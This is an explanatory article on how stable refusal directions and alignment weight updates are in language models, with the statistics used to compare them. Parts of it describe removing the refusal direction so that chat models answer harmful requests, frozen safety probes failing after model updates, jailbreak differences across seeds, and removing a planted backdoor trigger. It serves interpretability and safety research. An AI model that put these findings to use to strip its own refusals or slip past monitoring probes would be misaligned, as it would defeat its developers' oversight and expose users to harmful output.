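# How Stable Are the Directions That Alignment Training Leaves in a Language Model?

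## What alignment training changes inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in matrices. Developers first set these weights in pretraining, where the network learns to predict text. They then adjust the same weights in alignment training so that the model follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Researchers who compare models before and after alignment training often summarise the change as a direction, either in the network's internal states or in its weights. Such a summary is more useful if a second measurement, or a second training run, would find the same direction.

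### From base model to assistant

After pretraining and before any alignment training, the network is called a base model. It continues text, so it may continue an instruction as if it were the opening of a document. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, includes an example of a small base model doing this.

Three methods make up most alignment training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers by raising the probability of each token in the answer, given the prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses triples, which *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark for detecting training data, defines as a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began. In reinforcement learning,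 the model writes its own answers and a scorer grades them. The scorer may be a second network trained on human rankings or a program that checks whether a sum is right.

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is convenient to study because the institute released a checkpoint (the saved weights) from the end of every training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then on 100 billion tokens of code, mathematics and general knowledge in "midtraining", and then on long documents. The developers applied SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order, to make two assistants, one that writes out its reasoning and one that answers directly. In a separate branch, they applied reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO.

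The two phases overlap in this recipe. The midtraining data deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces, so the Olmo base model was trained on the assistant's format before alignment training began. The alignment stages covered mathematics, coding and general conversation as well as instruction following, so refusal can account for only part of what they changed in the weights.

### Directions in the residual stream

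Almost all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token a transformer keeps a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and carries it from layer to layer. That vector is the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and its value at any depth is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step from layer $l$ to the next, at token position $i$, as

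$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention component, Attn, brings in information from the tokens up to position $i$. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on one token at a time. Both only add to the residual stream, so what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. The model's activations are the values of these vectors for a particular prompt.

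The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the step from one point to another has a direction. Researchers observed long ago that a concept might correspond to such a direction. In the word embeddings of earlier networks, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so one vector can represent the change from male to female whatever the starting word.

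*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features that way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, but it doesn't imply that a given model represents refusal as a direction, so researchers have to measure that in the model itself.

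"Corresponds to a direction" can also mean several things. Following earlier work by Park and others, Lee and colleagues distinguish three conditions. The first is that all examples of a concept lie in one shared subspace, which is the set of all vectors one can build from a small number of chosen directions. The second is that a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, can read the concept off the activations. The third is that adding a vector to the activations changes the concept in the output. A direction can meet the second condition but not the third, since a network may carry information that its later layers never use.

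Individual coordinates of the residual stream mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. A fine-tuned model at least starts in its parent's coordinates, but models from separate pretraining runs have no shared starting point, so one must match their spaces before comparing their directions number by number.

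### Computing a refusal direction

To compute a refusal direction, researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at one layer and one token position, average within each set, and subtract:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t).$$

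Here $t$ is a request and $|D|$ is the number of requests in a set. The name for the procedure is difference in means.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. Three harmful requests give the activations (5, 4), (6, 6) and (7, 5), with mean (6, 5). Three harmless requests give (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), with mean (2, 2). The difference between the means is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives a direction of length 1, (0.8, 0.6). A new request's score is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second, so a request at (5, 5) scores 7.0. That is closer to the harmful mean's score of 7.8 than to the harmless mean's 2.8, so the request falls on the harmful side.

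If we replace the third harmful request with one whose activation is (7, 11), the harmful mean moves to (6, 7), the difference becomes (4, 5), and the direction rotates by about 14 degrees, even though the model has not changed.

In a real model, the researcher also has to choose which layer and token position to take activations from. Chat models wrap each request in a template, and Arditi and colleagues use the template tokens that follow the request, after the model has processed all of it but before it starts to answer. Each combination of layer and position gives a different candidate vector, even with the same model and prompts, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidates. For each model, they tested the candidates on separate requests and kept the one that had the most effect on refusal and little effect on anything else. Their 2024 finding of a single refusal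 direction concerns vectors chosen this way.

The formula compares two sets of requests sorted by content, not by whether the model refuses them, so the resulting direction also reflects any other differences between the sets, such as topic, length or tone. The same calculation also produces a vector in a base model that has had no refusal training, so experiments are needed to determine whether alignment training created the direction or put an existing one to use.

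### The weight update

The second object requires no prompts, only two checkpoints. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, write $W_0$ for the weights of the base model and $W_A$ for those of the aligned model, and define the weight update as

$$\Delta_A = W_A - W_0.$$

The subtraction gives one matrix of differences for each weight matrix in the network. Because $\Delta_A$ contains every change made by alignment training, the paper also defines a narrower update, $\Delta_S = W_S - W_0$, where $W_S$ comes from fine-tuning the base model only on harmless responses and refusals.

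A matrix with millions of entries has no obvious direction. Researchers extract some with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Each $v$ is a direction in the matrix's input space, and each $u$ is a direction in its output space. The $v$'s are at right angles to one another, and so are the $u$'s. The singular values $\sigma$ give the sizes of the pieces, largest first. Each piece multiplies the input's component along $v$ by $\sigma$ and adds that much of $u$ to the output. For example, the update with rows (4.8, 3.6) and (6.4, 4.8) has a single piece, with $\sigma = 10$, $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. One piece is enough because the second column is three quarters of the first.

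A matrix's rank is the number of pieces with a singular value above zero. A matrix is low-rank if a few pieces reproduce it exactly or almost exactly, which is usually measured by their share of the sum of the squared singular values. If the values are 10, 1 and 1, the first piece accounts for 100/102 of the sum, or 98 per cent. Ponkshe and colleagues keep the leading singular directions of each update and treat the subspace they span as the candidate "alignment subspace". The analyst chooses how many directions to keep, much like choosing the layer for a refusal direction. The term low-rank describes one matrix at a time. A model with 32 layers and seven weight matrices in each has 224 updates, each with its own leading directions, so even if every update had rank one, the network as a whole would not have a single direction.

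Some updates are low-rank by construction. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, put forward the hypothesis that the weight changes of fine-tuning have a low "intrinsic rank", and they built a training method on it. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original matrix and learns two thin ones whose product is the update:

$$W_0 + \Delta W = W_0 + BA.$$

In LoRA, $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the update $BA$ has rank at most $r$, which is far smaller than the dimensions of $W_0$. For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, a size used in GPT-3, a full update has about 151 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ together have 49,152 when $r = 2$. Because LoRA's design limits the rank, a low-rank LoRA update is not evidence about alignment. Under full fine-tuning, which does not restrict the rank, a low-rank update would be an empirical finding.

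LoRA also makes the role of chance easy to see. A training run has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices. In LoRA, $A$ starts with random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ is zero and training begins from the unaltered model. While $B$ is zero, the gradient for $A$ is also zero, so the first training step changes only $B$. That first update can therefore act only on the $r$ input directions drawn at random for $A$. Later steps change $A$ as well, and only a second run with another seed can show how much the initial draw still affects the result.

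### Why the two objects can part company

The refusal direction and the weight update have a definite relation. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, show that, for small changes and under certain conditions, altering the weights acts like adding something to the activations. For a single matrix and an input $h$ this is one line of algebra:

$$(W + \Delta W)h = Wh + \Delta W h.$$

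The last term is the shift, which varies with the input. Adila and colleagues also show that the equivalence is limited, because changing an MLP's output weights alters only what the layer adds to the residual stream, while a linear change to the stream after the layer also alters what the stream already contained.

The refusal direction and the weight update need not be equally stable. Suppose the inputs to the matrix $W$ stay the same during training, and $d$ is the mean input on harmful requests minus the mean input on harmless ones. The difference in mean outputs is $Wd$ before training and $Wd + \Delta W d$ after it, so the refusal direction reflects the update only through its effect on $d$. For example, if $d = (1, 0)$, an update with rows (4, 0) and (3, 0) adds (4, 3) to the difference, and so does an update with rows (4, 7) and (3, −2). Two training runs could therefore produce the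 same refusal direction with very different weight updates. The refusal direction can also change while the weight update stays the same, because measuring the same model with new prompts changes $d$. In a deep network, the two can diverge further because changes in early layers alter the inputs to later ones.

Neither object is a proxy for behaviour. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that later fine-tuning can restore a behaviour without reversing the weight edit that had suppressed it.

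### What can vary

Developers already rely on directions staying the same when a model is updated. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes monitors, often linear probes, that developers train on one checkpoint's activations and leave frozen as the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites work by Kramár and colleagues that informed probes against misuse in Google's Gemini. Defences that steer later fine-tuning around a "safety subspace" also depend on stable directions, as do audits that look for a known direction in a new checkpoint. If the direction has moved, the defence protects the wrong part of the weights and the audit tests for the wrong direction.

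Whether a direction is stable is too vague a question to answer without specifying what changes between two measurements. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only relative to a model, a location inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. For a direction thought to come from alignment training, the model's training history also belongs on that list.

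| Factor | What changes | What ideally stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring prompts | The harmful and harmless requests in the averages | Every weight of the model |
| Seed of alignment training | Data order, random starting values such as LoRA's $A$ | Base model, data, method |
| Seed of pretraining | The base model's random starting weights and data order | Pretraining data, alignment recipe |
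| Training method | SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning; LoRA or full fine-tuning | Base model and, as far as possible, data |
| Later fine-tuning | Further training of a model that is already aligned | The aligned model at the start |
| Training data | The examples in alignment training | Base model, method |
| Model family | Architecture, size, data and recipe, usually all at once | The measuring procedure |

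The pretraining seed and the safety-training seed are easy to confuse, but a comparison that varies only the second reveals little about the effect of the first. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) vary both. They take base models from three pretraining seeds for each of 25 pretraining data recipes, then give each base model the same safety training under two further seeds, for a total of 150 models. These models are small, with one billion parameters in the main set. At larger sizes, pretraining is the part that takes longest to repeat. Ettinger and colleagues put base-model training at about 47 of the 56 days spent training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that writes out its reasoning.

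## How to tell whether two directions or subspaces agree

Each comparison in the table above gives a number, such as a cosine of 0.3 or an overlap of 0.6. To interpret it, a reader needs to know what value unrelated directions would give and how far measurement error alone would separate two estimates of the same direction.

### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The usual measure for two directions $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity,

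$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a^{\top} b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The two difference vectors in the earlier toy example, (4, 3) and (4, 5), have a cosine of 31 / (5 × 6.40), or 0.97. Squaring a cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, so directions with a cosine of 0.5 have only a quarter in common.

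In a space with many dimensions, two random directions $a$ and $b$ are almost always nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the axes so that $a$ lies along the first one, and $b$ has length 1, their cosine is the first coordinate of $b$. The squares of $b$'s $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.71 in two dimensions and about 0.016 at $d = 4096$, the width of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B.

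At that width, a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above chance, yet the two directions are 84 degrees apart, and only 1 per cent of the squared length of one lies along the other. This is good evidence that the directions are related but not the same.

The $1/\sqrt{d}$ rule assumes that every direction is equally likely, but activations vary far more along some directions than others. Difference vectors for two unrelated concepts can therefore both point partly along the high-variance directions and have a cosine similarity well above 0.016. One remedy is to shuffle the harmful and harmless labels, recompute the difference, and use the resulting cosines as the baseline. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measures how much activations vary along the refusal direction and, for a similar reason, draws its random directions to match the covariance of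 the activations.

Searching over many candidates also raises the cosine expected by chance. If an analyst compares one direction with 160 unrelated, independent candidates at $d = 4096$, the largest cosine, ignoring sign, will usually be around 0.045. The sign can be ignored for singular vectors because it is arbitrary, since flipping both $u$ and $v$ leaves the matrix unchanged. It matters for refusal directions, where a cosine of −0.9 between two of them would mean that harmful requests lie on opposite sides.

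### Principal angles and the overlap score

Comparing the singular vectors of two weight updates one by one is risky. If an update's first two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the matrix can rotate the first two singular vectors within the plane they span. The cosine between the old and new first vectors may then be close to zero even though the plane has hardly moved, so it is safer to compare the planes.

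Principal angles do this for subspaces of any size. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors at right angles to the first pair, and so on until the smaller subspace runs out of dimensions. To compute them, write an orthonormal basis (vectors of length 1, at right angles to each other) for each subspace as the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, and take the singular value decomposition of the product:

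$$Q_A^{\top} Q_B = P \,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1, \dots, \cos\theta_k)\, R^{\top}.$$

The singular values are the cosines of the angles. An angle near 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, and an angle near 90° means that one subspace contains a direction nearly orthogonal to the other subspace.

The overlap score is the average of the squared cosines. For subspaces of $k_1$ and $k_2$ dimensions,

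$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|Q_A^{\top} Q_B\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and for random subspaces its expected value is $\max(k_1,k_2)/d$. The reasoning is the same as for cosines: a random unit vector has, on average, a share $k/d$ of its squared length inside a given $k$-dimensional subspace.

Take a space of four dimensions with axes $e_1$ to $e_4$. One plane contains $e_1$ and $e_2$. The other contains $e_1$ and $\cos 60°\,e_2 + \sin 60°\,e_3$, so it shares the first axis and tilts away from the second. The product of the bases is

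$$Q_A^{\top} Q_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the angles are 0° and 60° and the overlap is (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625. The chance level is 2/4, or 0.5, and about one pair of random planes in five would score at least 0.625. In four dimensions the result means very little. Put the same two planes in a space of 4,096 dimensions and the overlap is still 0.625, but the chance level falls to 2/4096, or 0.0005. The score is now 1,280 times what unrelated planes would average, and nobody would put it down to luck.

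The chance level also rises with the number of directions kept. Two random subspaces that each span a quarter of the available dimensions overlap by 0.25 on average, regardless of the model's width. If $k_1 + k_2$ exceeds $d$, any two subspaces must share at least one direction. Ponkshe and colleagues, who use the score to compare safety updates with harmful ones, set $k$ to the number of directions needed to reach a chosen share of the update's squared singular values. This number varies by matrix, so the chance level does too. When the two subspaces differ in size, a score of 1 means only that the larger contains the smaller.

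In an extreme case, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's weight matrices before and after fine-tuning and describes keeping all the singular vectors. For a square matrix of full rank, every principal angle is then 0°, because both sets of vectors span the entire space. Comparing whole weight matrices is also different from comparing updates. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so two models fine-tuned from the same base can have nearly the same leading singular directions even if their updates have nothing in common.

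An average can hide the direction that matters most. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two fine-tuning updates to a model that answers questions about images, one from clean data and one from data that planted a hidden trigger. Most of the principal angles between the top five directions of the two updates were below 30°, but one was above 70°. Removing the direction with that large angle from the update stopped the trigger from working. Four angles of 30° and one of 70° would give an overlap of 0.62, but so would five angles of about 38°, so it helps to report each angle.

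The Grassmann distance combines the angles differently:

$$d_G = \sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \dots + \theta_k^2},$$

with the angles in radians. For the planes in the example it is 1.05, out of a maximum of 2.22 for any two planes. Two planes with both angles at 37.8° have the same overlap of 0.625 but a distance of 0.93, since squaring the angles penalises a single large one more heavily. The maximum grows with $\sqrt{k}$, so distances for subspaces of different sizes are not comparable. In a wide model almost every random pair also lies close to the maximum, and a distance that looks large may still be far below chance.

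Both measures treat all the directions in a subspace alike, even though an update may have put nearly all its change into one of them. The energy share takes this into account. If $P_k$ is the matrix that projects onto a $k$-dimensional subspace, the share of an update $\Delta$ that falls inside is

$$\mathcal{E}_k(\Delta) = \frac{\|P_k \Delta\|_F^2}{\|\Delta\|_F^2}.$$

The earlier update has singular values 10, 1 and 1. If a second update's three-dimensional subspace contains the direction with singular value 10 but is at right angles to the other two, the overlap is only a third, while the energy share is 98 per cent. The energy share isn't symmetric. If most of the second update's change is in the two directions that the earlier update lacks, the share of its energy in the earlier update's subspace can be close to zero.

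A random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space is expected to hold $k/d$ of an update's energy, so a subspace with half the dimensions will hold about half the energy of any update. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore run two controls. One uses a random selection of the alignment or safety update's singular directions instead of the leading ones, and the other uses directions from a random matrix.

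Two updates can also agree on a matrix's output side (the left singular vectors, $u$) but differ on its input side (the right singular vectors, $v$). Ponkshe and colleagues' formulas use the left vectors, while Yang and colleagues use the right, so their scores would not be comparable even for the same pair of models.

### Measurement noise

A refusal direction is estimated from a limited number of requests, and in a wide model the errors add up over thousands of coordinates, so two estimates can differ even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose the true difference between the harmful and harmless means has length 8, each activation varies around its mean with variance 1 in every coordinate, and $d = 4096$. With 128 requests in each set, the error in the difference has an expected squared length of 2 × 4096 / 128 = 64, the same as that of the true difference. Two measurements of the same model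 with fresh requests from the same source would then have a cosine of about 64 / (64 + 64), or 0.5. With 1,024 requests per set, it would be about 0.89.

A split-half check measures this error. The researcher divides the prompts at random into two halves, computes the direction from each, and takes the agreement between them, $r_{1/2}$. Because each half is noisier than the full set, the Spearman–Brown formula converts the result into the reliability of the full estimate:

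$$\rho = \frac{2\, r_{1/2}}{1 + r_{1/2}}.$$

In the example with 128 requests, halves of 64 would agree at 0.33, and the formula gives 0.5, as it should.

Reliabilities then allow a correction. As *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) sets out for correlations, noise shrinks the true agreement by a known factor:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}.$$

If two directions have an observed agreement of 0.81 and each has a reliability of 0.90, the corrected agreement is 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.90. Noise therefore explains only part of the apparent difference between them.

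Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training of twelve models with the same seeds, changing only how the work was divided among the GPUs, so each copy should have behaved almost identically to its original. They estimated from 20 responses how often each model failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt. The rates of original and copy correlated at 0.945 before the correction for noise and 0.9999 after it. *The Illusion of Robustness* measures how irrelevant context changes models' accuracy on individual questions, and there noise doesn't explain the low correlations. On one benchmark, the correlations between models were near zero even though the reliabilities were at least 0.75 for all eight models.

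The correction is easy to misuse. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) warns against treating a corrected value as calibrated when its reliabilities come from half the data and the observed agreement from all of it. If the 0.90 in the example above were a half-sample figure, the full reliability would be 0.947 and the corrected agreement 0.855. The same paper treats a measurement with reliability below 0.3 as unresolvable, so a low correlation does not count as evidence of no relation. Corrected values can also exceed 1, as a few of Chang and colleagues' do. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measurements are independent. When researchers measure two related models with the same prompts, an unusual prompt pushes both directions the same way, which makes the observed agreement too high, and the correction raises it further.

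A bootstrap gives a range instead of a single reliability figure. The researcher draws prompts from the original set with replacement, recomputes the comparison, and repeats this many times. The range reflects uncertainty only from the items the researcher resampled. For one comparison of refusal-direction scores, Chang and colleagues' 95 per cent interval was 0.384 to 0.418 when they resampled prompts, and 0.303 to 0.548 when they resampled the three base models.

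A direction can be reliable without being a direction for refusal. Chang and colleagues scored prompts by their position along refusal directions from two halves of the data, and found reliabilities of 0.993 to 0.999. But 84 per cent of their harmful instructions ended in a word, against 19 per cent of the harmless ones, many of which ended in punctuation or another kind of token. The direction could therefore partly reflect how the prompts end. Both halves of the data contain this difference, so detecting its effect requires a set of prompts built differently.

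### When two models do not share coordinates

The comparisons so far assume that both directions use the same coordinates. This assumption fails for models from separate pretraining runs because, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, one can rotate a model's residual stream and its weights together without changing what the model does. Suppose model A has the refusal direction (0.8, 0.6), and model B is the same network with its coordinates rotated by 90 degrees. B's refusal direction is then (−0.6, 0.8), and its cosine with A's is exactly 0, although the two models behave identically. In Chang and colleagues' models, refusal directions from pretraining runs with different seeds had an average cosine of −0.021. We can't tell from this average alone whether the models use different mechanisms or only different axes. If two models have different widths, the cosine is undefined.

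*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) describes the problem more generally. Any invertible change of coordinates $M$ in the stream leaves the network's function unchanged if the following layers absorb its inverse. A vector $\delta$ added to the activations becomes $M\delta$, and a vector $v$ that later layers use to read the activations becomes $M^{-\top}v$. The product $v^{\top}\delta$, which measures the effect of adding $\delta$ on what those layers read along $v$, stays the same, but the angle between two added vectors generally changes unless $M$ is a rotation up to scale. Comparing models after a rotation therefore assumes that their spaces differ by little more than a rotation and a uniform scaling.

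The standard way to find the rotation is orthogonal Procrustes, which Schönemann published in 1966. Run both models on the same $n$ prompts, subtract each model's mean activation, and stack the results as the rows of $X$ and $Y$. Then find

$$Q = \arg\min_{Q^{\top}Q = I} \|XQ - Y\|_F .$$

Rotating $X$ does not change its length, so minimising the distance between $XQ$ and $Y$ is the same as maximising their agreement. The solution is $Q = UV^{\top}$, where $X^{\top}Y = U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition. $Q$ may include a reflection as well as a rotation. The researcher multiplies A's refusal direction by $Q$ and takes the cosine between the result and B's refusal direction.

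Rotating one model's space before comparing it with another's can greatly change the result. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tested language models trained separately on different languages by looking for each text's match in the other model's space. The search succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time without a map and 88.7 per cent after one rotation. More flexible maps brought matching texts even closer together on average but found fewer matches, because they stretched some axes and distorted the angles.

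*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists three requirements of the method: equal widths, paired data, and spaces related by a rotation. The equal-width requirement can be relaxed. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) match a model of width 3,584 to models of width 4,096 by applying the same formula to a rectangular matrix. The resulting map acts as a rotation on at most 3,584 dimensions and discards the rest.

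The number of prompts matters more. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) fits a rotation with 750 claims in a space of at least 3,072 dimensions, so the rotation is arbitrary outside the directions that the claims span. Those remaining directions carried at most 1.7 per cent of a new activation and made no practical difference, but a study of one narrow direction should check that its data cover that direction.

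A good fit on the fitting data also proves little, because some rotation will carry any single direction exactly onto any other. The test has to use data held out from the fit. *Double Trouble* (2026), on models pretrained in one or two languages, fits the rotation on one set of English words and measures disagreement on other concepts. It then compares the result with the disagreement between separate English-only runs, which comes from retraining alone. Any averages subtracted should also come only from the fitting words, as in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026).

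The most useful control is to refit the rotation on mismatched prompts, so that each row of $X$ and the corresponding row of $Y$ come from different requests. If the map still appears to work, its success doesn't depend on any correspondence between the models. Bosco and Srinivasan trained a linear probe for harmful requests on one model and rotated it into another. The rotated probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one essentially every time when the rotation was fitted on matched prompts, but only 33 per cent of the time when it was fitted on mismatched prompts, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

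They also show why the restriction to rotations matters. With an unrestricted linear map, even random directions from the first model could have a cosine of up to 0.515 with the second model's refusal direction, because such a map can shrink every direction except the one that separates the fitting data. A rotation cannot do that, but its weakness is that it mainly matches the directions with the most variance. The cosine between a rotated refusal direction and the second model's own ranged from 0.35 to 0.998, depending on how Bosco and Srinivasan scaled the activations before fitting.

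If the fitting prompts include both harmful and harmless requests, the mismatched control can't show whether the rotation has learned anything beyond those two labels. The contrast between the two sets is one of the patterns the rotation learns to match, and a full shuffle destroys it along with the pairing of individual prompts. Shuffling only within each set would keep the contrast and show whether the rotation had learned anything more.

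### Comparing whole representations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the coordinate problem without fitting a map. It asks whether two models find the same prompts similar to one another. In its linear form, with $X$ and $Y$ centred as before,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F \,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}.$$

CKA is 1 if the similarities in the two spaces are proportional, and rotating either space does not change it. It also works for models of different widths. With few prompts and wide models, the plain formula gives inflated values even for unrelated data, so Murphy and Brostow use a debiased version that averages zero for such data. They compared the directions that most promote each word in the output across 23 language models from five families. In late layers, the average CKA between families was 0.78, against 0.002 with the words shuffled. Data preparation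 also affects CKA. For ordinary activations, clipping extreme values raised it from 0.76 to 0.88.

CKA can show where in a network two models differ. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained small models on formal derivations before ordinary text and found that their middle layers had a lower CKA with those of a model trained on text alone. But CKA gives no information about any one direction. For example, a model's activations might have two independent coordinates, one with variance 100 and one, for refusal, with variance 1. If a second model has the same first coordinate but an unrelated refusal coordinate with the same variance, the CKA is still 100² / (100² + 1²), or about 0.9999.

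The example is realistic, because in the aligned Olmo 3 model that *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* examines, activations vary less along the refusal direction than along at least 90% of the matched random directions. Two models could have near-perfect CKA and refuse by different means, or have low CKA because their knowledge of chemistry or French differs and still share a refusal direction.

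### Functional tests

A functional test checks whether one model's direction has the same effect in another. The researcher maps the direction across, adds it to the second model's activations or removes it from them, and compares the resulting change in behaviour with the change that the second model's own direction produces. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations between language models on 6,000 words and used them to map directions for 300 other words. Adding the rotated directions made the target model favour those words 92 per cent as strongly as adding directions from the best unrestricted linear map did. This figure is relative to another map's effect, not to the effect of the target model's own directions. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) compares rotated directions with the model's own and finds that they keep much of the steering effect, though the model's own directions appear to set an upper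 limit.

These tests need their own controls. Removing any direction does some damage, and in one of Bosco and Srinivasan's target models, removing a random direction raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 3.0 to 32.3 per cent. Removing the transported refusal direction raised it to 54.7 per cent, so more than half of the apparent effect was not specific to refusal. Automated judges can also score incoherent output as compliance. In another of the paper's tests, the judged success rate was 92.5 per cent, but only 3.0 per cent of those answers were coherent.

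Cosine similarity and effect on behaviour can disagree even when both are measured soundly, because behaviour depends on how later layers read the activations. Let $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.90, -0.44)$, which have a cosine of 0.9. If a later layer computes 0.2 times the first coordinate plus the second, adding $a$ changes its result by +0.20 and adding $b$ changes it by −0.26. The effects have opposite signs because the layer is most sensitive to the second coordinate, where the two directions differ most. Directions with a cosine of 0 can also have the same effect, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do if the layer adds the two coordinates.

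Chang and colleagues found both kinds of mismatch when they took a refusal direction from one pretraining run, rotated it into a model from another, and removed it. In three models, the rotated direction had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the closest of the target's candidate directions, yet removing it raised compliance with harmful requests 90 to 120 per cent as much as removing the target's own direction did. In three others, the cosine was above 0.9, but the effect was only 59 to 79 per cent as large. A ceiling effect may explain the first result, because the test cannot distinguish two directions if removing either makes the model answer nearly every request. It does not explain the second, and the researchers do not claim that the rotated direction is the same as the target's own.

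## The refusal direction measured with different prompts

The simplest comparison computes the refusal direction twice in the same model, using different prompts each time. Because the model's weights stay fixed, the two directions can be compared without a rotation. If they differ, either the samples were too small or the two sets contained different kinds of prompts.

### One direction in thirteen chat models

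The claim that a single direction controls refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions from 128 harmful requests, pooled from four published collections, and 128 harmless ones. They then selected one candidate and tested whether it caused refusal. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests, but with the direction removed they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. They also refused harmless requests when the direction was added. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

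These tests show that each model has at least one direction with this effect, but a different set of prompts might yield another that works equally well. All the refusals were also responses to harmful requests. Chat models also decline when the user has left out necessary information, wants something the model cannot do, or has asked a harmless question that sounds dangerous.

### Redrawing prompts of the same kind

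In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured how much the refusal direction depends on the prompts used to compute it. For Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from Google, they computed a reference direction from 11,872 harmful prompts that the model refused and 8,048 benign prompts that it answered. They then drew 100 samples, with 32 prompts of each type, and recomputed the direction from each sample. The mean cosine similarity with the reference was 0.96, and the lowest was 0.90.

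This compares a noisy estimate with an almost noiseless one. Two small samples each have their own error, so the expected cosine between them is about 0.96 × 0.96, or 0.92. Joad and colleagues also get 0.92 in a separate split-half comparison, and one of their tables lists 0.92 where the text has 0.96. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the cosine would be about 0.96 between two samples of 64 and about 0.98 between two samples of 128, the size Arditi and colleagues used. Noise is therefore a minor problem for this model.

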